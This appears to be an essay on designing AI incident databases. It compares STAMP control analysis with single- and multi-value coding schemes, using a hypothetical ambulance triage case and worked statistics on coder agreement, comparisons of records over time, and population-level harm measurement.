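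Ezell and colleagues borrowed from a method for analysing aviation accidents that also covers poor supervision and organisational practices. Their own three categories have no obvious place for a manager who rushed the release, so anyone tracing an agent's failure back to the company's decisions would have to add a category.

### Recording failed controls

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), published in 2004 by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, does include managers and regulators. In this model, accidents happen because the people and machines responsible for keeping a process safe did not control it adequately. The investigator draws these controllers in layers, from the operator up to the company and the regulator, and shows the instructions each one sends down and the information that comes back. The investigator then asks what each controller was supposed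 to prevent, whether its action was missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short, and why that action seemed reasonable at the time.

In the triage case, the analysis would cover the software's ranking, the dispatcher's failure to check it, why the dispatcher trusted it, and whether managers ever received figures on how often it was wrong. If they did not, the record would list missing feedback as a failed control, even if no manager had made an identifiable mistake that night.

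The method is even more useful for the traffic jam. The council could close the street but had no routing data, and each app company could change its routes but could not see what the others recommended. Nobody controlled the combined traffic. A STAMP record would describe that gap where the MIT record has "Other", and would suggest a remedy, such as requiring the companies to share live data with the council. For risks that do not follow a direct path, Chin recommends a related technique that applies Leveson's model before an accident happens.

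STAMP investigators need a good deal of time, as well as interviews and internal documents that a news article cannot replace. They must also judge who ought to have been in control. Most people would accept that the council has some responsibility for emergency routes. But calling the lack of a limit on automation a "failed control" in the case of the missing entry-level jobs assumes that there should have been a limit, which is a political question. STAMP analyses are also difficult to count because each diagram is different.

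### One incident under two schemes

A database could borrow from several of these designs without drawing a diagram for every record. Suppose triage software ranks a heart-attack call too low, which delays the ambulance by ten minutes, and the dispatcher does not read the caller's words. An alarm should have alerted a supervisor, but it was off, and the inquiry cannot establish whether a person or a software update disabled it. The ambulance then loses another ten minutes in traffic, and the patient, who would have survived a fifteen-minute delay, dies.

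If a scheme allows only one value per field, the coder records the entity as "Other". Intent is probably "Other" too, because someone may have disabled the alarm deliberately. A scheme that accepts several contributions would keep much more information.

| Contribution | Actor | Reason if no actor | Intent | Confidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking too low | AI: triage software | – | Unintentional | High |
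| Ranking not checked | Human: dispatcher | – | Unintentional | High |
| Alarm off | Unknown | No record of who or what disabled it | Unknown | Low |
| Traffic jam | None decisive | Inquiry examined the routing data | Not applicable | High |

The difference also shows in the totals. Of the 100 hypothetical incidents used earlier to compare machine classifiers, 12 involved both an AI and a human decision, 12 had an unstated actor and 6 had no actor.

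| Share of incidents | One value allowed | Several values and reasons allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision contributed | 45% | 57% |
| Human decision contributed | 25% | 37% |
| Actor unknown | No separate code | 12% |
| No decisive actor | No separate code | 6% |
| "Other" | 30% | Not needed |
| Total | 100% | 112% |

The right-hand column adds up to more than 100% because the 12 mixed incidents count twice. If the other codes are correct, AI contributed to between 57% of the incidents (if no unknown actor was an AI system) and 69% (if every unknown actor was). If coders had low confidence in 9 of the 57 AI entries, a cautious reader could leave those out and use 48% as the lower limit.

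Suppose investigators later solve 8 of the 12 unknown cases and find an AI decision behind 4, a human decision behind 3 and no decisive actor in 1. If the scheme allows only the single value "Other", its share falls from 30% to 23%, and the totals don't show how much further it could fall. When coders also record the reason for choosing "Other", the totals show that the unknown share falls from 12% to 4% and the share with no decisive actor rises from 6% to 7%. Better reporting could therefore lower "Other" by at most another 4 points.

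The richer scheme has its own bias. It will record more contributors for incidents that had inquiries, because a long inquiry finds more of them than a short article does. If inquiries become more common, the share of incidents coded with a human contribution may rise even though people's behavior hasn't changed. The database would also need to record the type of source, so that analysts can compare incidents documented in similar ways.

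### Time, agreement and old records

Coding the four contributions above takes about twenty entries, compared with three in the MIT scheme, so each record takes longer. If a full record took an hour and a short one ten minutes, coding the AI Incident Database's 1,460 incidents would take 1,460 hours instead of about 243. A small team working at the pace of CSET's annotators would not finish before the database had grown again.

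A random sample would solve much of this problem. Coders could write a short record for every incident and a full record for a random 200, which would take about 200 extra hours. If 6% of the sample had no decisive actor, the margin of error would be roughly 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but not to track small yearly changes.

People who file reports also have limited time. Sidhu and colleagues note that some details are hard to establish at first and may be better covered by optional or follow-up questions. Reporters using the European Commission's template already give a likely cause early on and the root cause in the final report. Training also matters. Doctors regularly fill in death certificates incorrectly, according to Johnson and colleagues, but courses in the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Peru greatly increased the number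 of correct ones.

A harder problem is that coders agree on fewer whole records as the number of fields grows. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each field, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all of a three-field record 73% of the time and on all of an eight-field record only 43% of the time. Part of this drop is misleading, because the coders are no worse at any one question. The old scheme also hid some disagreements, since two coders who now enter "unknown" and "none decisive" would both have entered "Other".

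That disagreement will probably be common, because a vague article can look like an article about a harm that had no decisive actor. It would help to have a strict rule that coders enter "none decisive" only if an inquiry has looked for a decisive choice and explained why it found none, and enter "unknown" otherwise. The count of absent actors would then be a minimum, and a very low one in a database built from news reports. Coders could use the "known" and "potential" labels in the GMF taxonomy to record suspicions that fall short of this standard.

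New categories can also make figures from before and after the change harder to compare. Before the ICD's eighth revision, coders assumed that an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause was due to syphilis. Changing that assumption could change the statistics even if people's health stayed the same. WHO warns anyone comparing figures over time to watch for such shifts.

When a coding scheme changes, statisticians can measure the effect by coding some cases twice. When the United States moved to ICD-10, the National Center for Health Statistics coded deaths from 1996 under both the old and the new revision, to measure how much the change alone would alter the number of deaths attributed to each cause. AI databases could do the same with a few hundred records. They could also keep publishing the old categories, because a program can turn "unknown", "mixed" and "none decisive" back into "Other",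 though it can't do the reverse. The MIT team's first draft had separate codes for these cases, and if coders had used them from the start, the team could still have published its simpler three-value version.

### When to count people instead of incidents

A coding scheme can only classify harms that someone has recorded. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected.

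Population figures can reveal harm that no single case shows. Suppose a city's ambulances answer 50,000 serious calls a year and 2% of the patients die, about 1,000 people. Navigation apps then slow the ambulances slightly, and the death rate rises to 2.1%. Fifty more people die each year, but nobody can tell which of the 1,050 deaths the delays caused. An incident database might have no record of the extra deaths.

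Even in the population figures, this would take time to show. The yearly total typically varies by about 30 through chance alone, so 50 extra deaths in one year could be due to chance. After four years there would be 200 extra deaths, while the typical chance variation would be only about 60, so the increase would be much harder to attribute to chance. Analysts would still have to rule out other explanations, such as an ageing population, perhaps by comparing streets where the apps sent more traffic with similar streets where they did not.

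Critch and Russell compare harms of this kind to lead in food. The amount in one meal is too small to notice, but lead builds up and damages mental health. Regulators therefore test food and set limits instead of waiting for reports of harm. For AI, the equivalent would be to regularly measure things like ambulance response times, hiring by age group or trust in news, before and after a technology spreads.

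Incident records are better when the details of a case could prevent the next one. Average response times would not have shown that the dispatcher had the caller's words on screen but did not read them. Population figures are better when each contribution is too small to notice or nobody can identify the victims, as with the entry-level jobs.
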